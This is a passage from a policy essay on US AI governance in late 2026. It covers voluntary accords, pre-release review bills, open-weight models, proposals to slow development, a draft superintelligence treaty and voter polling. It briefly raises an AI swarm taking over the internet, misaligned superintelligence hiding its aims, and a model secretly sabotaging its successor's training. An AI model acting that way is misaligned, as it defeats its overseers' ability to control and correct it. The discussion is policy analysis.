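| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block a model and limit the pace of development | Two Democrats, one Republican |

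Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to its speed and flexibility. Six rival developers accepted the same four controls within three weeks of the first serious public talk of a slowdown, and they can change their methods whenever the tests improve. A law takes longer to pass and much longer to correct. If Congress writes today's tests into a statute, developers might have to keep running them after they stop being informative.

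Opponents of binding rules also fear losing ground to China, where developers would not have to wait 60 days for an NSA review. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow by about 40% in that time. But a review delays the release of a finished model, and the developer can keep training the next one. The delay hurts the country's research lead less than it hurts the developer's sales, which matter to companies that borrow heavily.

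Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, says America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. She was objecting to fifty different state laws, which is a reason for a single federal rule. Gottheimer says his bill is about winning the race "the right way". A review could even help protect the American lead if it covered security. Wiblin thinks it's entirely possible that China's government is stealing the weights of American models, which would give it fuller access to them than the US government has.

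The innovation argument is stronger for small companies, because a review costs them a larger share of their income. But voluntary rules can also favour large companies. Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that smaller developers were unhappy about rules they could not read. The same week, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia discussed frontier regulation at the White House. If the rules were in a published law, small developers would at least know what they had to do.

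The best argument for a law is that it can be enforced, whereas nobody can penalise a company for breaking the accord itself. But a law needs people to carry it out. Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, a developer may release its model if the government misses the deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but if the agency has too few reviewers, models would be released without being examined. Gottheimer says private testers cannot make up for the shortage because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

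The bill would also miss some dangers that have already appeared. A review before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The draft SAFE AI Act deals with this by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally.

The White House has opposed much milder laws than these. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill in 2026 that would have made large developers publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. Both camps of experts support similar measures. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator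 in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

The accord will soon provide some evidence, since the companies have until 31 December to hire external auditors. If a company misses the deadline or ignores its auditor's findings, and faces no consequences, people who prefer voluntary rules should reconsider. Supporters of compulsory review should reconsider if government reviewers repeatedly use their full 60 days and find nothing that the companies' auditors had missed.

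### Models that anyone can download

Narayanan and Kapoor want more developers to publish their models' weights, at least for now. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue against "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open models.

They doubt that such policies can work for long. Many organisations already share their code, data and training methods, and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Criminals can ignore licensing requirements. To keep a restriction effective, a government would have to watch more and more computers as the necessary equipment became cheaper.

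Narayanan and Kapoor also think restriction makes society more vulnerable. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in all the products that use it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relies on keeping models secret has little protection once somebody leaks one. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees can study them closely enough to make them safer. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on controls on dangerous materials and equipment, such as DNA screening, to protect against biological weapons.

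Their objection is partly moral. They believe a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many opponents of California's vetoed AI safety bill had no financial interest in it and thought the state was exceeding its authority.

The first argument for restricting open models is that nobody can recall a model once it is published. If OpenAI learns that criminals are misusing one of its closed models, it can block their accounts, tighten the safeguards for every user or switch the model off. The developer of an open model can do none of this, because other people already have copies on their own computers, and they can train those copies to stop refusing dangerous requests. A developer that keeps a model closed can still decide to publish it later.

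A model may also help an attacker more than published information does. Written instructions for growing a pathogen don't explain why a beginner's particular attempt failed, but a capable model might. The argument that dangerous information is already online therefore becomes weaker as models get better at teaching.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nobody can control how an open model spreads once it is released. Their advice to be ready to change course would therefore work only if governments acted before a dangerous model was released, and they would need a reliable way to recognise it in advance.

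Developers could delay publishing a model's weights instead of ruling it out. A company could first give a model that finds software flaws to the people who repair software, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, and publish the weights once they had fixed the flaws. This would reduce the danger from cyberattacks, but the company would still decide who gets early access, and a small hospital might be last. Delay would help less against biological attacks, because distributing a vaccine takes far longer than distributing a software update.

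An American restriction would also leave Chinese open models available. Gottheimer's other bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would ban them from federal devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Private companies and citizens could still use them, though the law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to look harder at American companies that host them (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

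Researchers could settle part of this dispute by measuring "marginal risk", which is how much more harm people can do with an open model than with the tools they already have. For example, they could ask beginners to carry out harmless versions of the laboratory steps for making a pathogen, giving an open model to half of them. If that half did much better, publishing such models would be hard to justify. If defenders with open models kept repairing flaws faster than attackers exploited them, through several generations of models, the case for restriction would weaken, at least for cybersecurity.

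### Whether to slow development

In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down so that safety work can catch up. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment (New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*).

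Amodei wants the leading companies to admit outside evaluators and, with help from the US and other democratic governments, to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He then wants those governments to negotiate with authoritarian ones. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the possible agreements in order of how difficult he thinks they would be. The easiest would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival countries to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement would be harder still. A general limit on AI development, or a pause, would be the hardest.

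Amodei thinks a country would lose little by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors could count missile silos, but there is no agreed way yet to measure progress in AI research.

Sam Altman supported Amodei but stressed that pacing does not mean stopping. He expects progress to remain rapid, though slower than it could be, because safety measures take time and money. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would be setting the rules for everybody. Amodei had suggested that the government exempt the companies from competition law, since rivals who agree to slow down might otherwise be breaking it. Gomez argued that commercially aligned companies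 should not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". His objection resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's about restricting models, and it is a good reason to have public officials set any limit.

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown is possible in theory but "highly unrealistic", because so many companies and governments would have to cooperate. She suggests that governments instead make companies more responsible for the risks they create and limit their data centres' access to electricity and water.

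Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection to slowing down. They believe AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use. If so, slower research would delay useful inventions without making hospitals or banks any safer. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this argument because it happened before OpenAI had released the models involved. But it is a reason to control tests more tightly, not necessarily to slow development.

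Neither America nor China has accepted a limit on AI development. In November Trump said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Xi Jinping has called for human control of AI, but the understandings he and Trump have announced do not limit how fast either country may develop it. China also has reason to distrust any limit that would preserve America's lead, especially while America restricts China's supply of chips.

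### A treaty against superintelligence

Some researchers want to go much further than Amodei. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that is substantially better than people at all mental work. The halt would last until somebody could build such AI safely, which might take decades.

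The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The limit for the ban would be a hundredth of the level at which California requires disclosure. It would have been illegal to train DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, although people could keep using existing models. To make cheating difficult, governments would track down AI chips and move them into monitored data centres. Outside those centres, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

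Chip limits would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. So Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. The research ban is the weakest part of the plan, because a new algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' notes, whereas inspectors can find a data centre by its electricity use. The ban also restricts freedom in the way that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

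Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have other drawbacks. It would sacrifice useful AI and America's technological lead, hurt financial markets, expose secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, while the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. Someone who thinks such percentages have no sound basis will not be persuaded. But Scher and colleagues also note that a halt would prevent mass unemployment and misuse, so people could support it without fearing extinction.

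They explain why one country cannot do this alone. If only the United States stopped, they estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They concede that the political will for a worldwide treaty does not exist, and set out stages that would lead to one. They see expert staff, chip records and whistleblower protection as the first steps towards a halt, while many sceptics support the same measures in the hope that a halt will prove unnecessary.

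The draft SAFE AI Act contains a domestic version of pacing. The Commerce Department's testing centre could require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to have "meaningful human oversight" of their research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. At the present rate, METR's time horizon would grow about 23-fold over those 18 months.

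Evidence about recursive self-improvement would probably change the most minds, since Narayanan and Kapoor already concede that it would count against their view. Finding that a model had secretly sabotaged its successor's training would also strengthen the case for a limit. But Amodei's case would weaken if researchers found a reliable way to check a model's goals, or if several years of automated research failed to speed up progress.

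### Do institutions postpone the hard choices?

Some people who want stronger limits suspect that new institutions are a substitute for those limits. The accord supports their suspicion. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Elham Tabassi of Brookings told Huamani and Chan that even independent auditing remains "company-controlled" until companies publish firm commitments.

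The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, shows how governments could use funding for experts to avoid regulation. It would have given the testing centre $100 million a year for three years and made developers report serious incidents. It would also have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models for three years, which would have suspended most of the binding rules that existed. One safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against suspending the states' powers.

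Wiblin supports more money for the centre but considers this kind of measure far too weak. He thinks companies need time to test their models and check their work while AI is near human level. Otherwise, he expects that developers will more likely than not build superintelligent machines that have the wrong aims and can hide them.

The charge is fair against an institution that only gathers information and cannot bring about action, but not against institutions in general, because the stronger proposals depend on them. The SAFE AI Act needs government evaluators who can work inside companies, and the treaty needs inspectors who understand chips. Congress has also not stopped at the accord. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare are all stronger than the June draft, and none would override stricter state laws. Accidents and an election probably did more than any institution to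 bring about these bills, so they are weak evidence that expert bodies lead to action.

### Do they lead to overregulation?

People who fear heavy regulation make the opposite charge, that a modest office will acquire more and more power. Recent events lend them some support. The June draft had the testing centre write voluntary guidelines. Six months later, in December, the SAFE AI Act draft would let the same centre limit how fast a company's models improve.

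But the proposals changed mainly because of what AI agents did in between. Lawmakers who want to restrict AI can give the job to an existing agency without creating a new office, as Gottheimer and Lawler did with the NSA. Without expert advice, they may restrict the wrong things. Wiblin expects that after a much worse accident, voters may want AI companies punished, and most lawmakers involved will know little about AI. Opponents of regulation therefore have their own reason to want expert staff and carefully drafted limits before that happens.

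Governments can also overreach without passing a law. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, even though the June order disclaims licensing. If they are right, companies already need permission to release a model, with no published criteria and no right of appeal. A law with deadlines and stated grounds for refusal would restrain officials more than this arrangement.

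The campaign against data centres may be the clearest current example of overreach. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that towns may refuse them but objects to Bernie Sanders's call for a national ban, which would override local decisions. It adds that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. A ban on data centres also affects harmless uses of AI as much as dangerous ones, and it may move the computers to a country with weaker supervision.

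Records of what an institution does would help to test the charges of delay and overregulation. If its warnings lead to no decisions and deadlines pass without consequences, the people who complain of delay are right. Those who warned of overregulation are right if it keeps widening the definition of a covered model or demands reviews that never change a release. Both charges could be true of the same institution, for instance if it burdens small developers but never confronts a large one.

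### What American voters want

In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI had developed "too fast" (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). Wiblin cites a similar figure of 67%, with only 2% thinking progress is too slow. He also reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, would keep safety rules even if they slowed development. He does not name the pollsters. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

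These answers show broad support for rules but reveal little about which rules people want. Someone who wants more regulation may be thinking of children's chatbots, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may never have heard of an AI treaty. An NBC exit poll in November found that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question covered both AI and data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills could have answered yes without worrying about losing control of AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races.

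Campaigners are nevertheless asking for drastic measures. Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. In early December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier development, with a budget of at least $1 million. It has modelled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

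### The next Congress

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the House that meets in January, slightly more than Wiblin did. Democrats would therefore need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Most bills need only 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. The current bills lapse when this Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

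Hashim expects a strong law early in 2027, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks the election defeat will embolden Republicans to defy Trump, and might even persuade Trump to sign. But National Law Review says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election. Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes, and some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special AI panel because it would take over part of their work. Only one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, has backed the SAFE AI Act. Jay Obernolte wrote the first FRONTIER Act with Trahan but has not signed on to her revised version.

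Congress can do a good deal without the president's agreement. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, and from January their committees can issue subpoenas. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) notes that Congress also controls the budget. Wiblin suggests funding the testing centre through a bill that the government needs to stay open, because Trump would find such a bill hard to veto.
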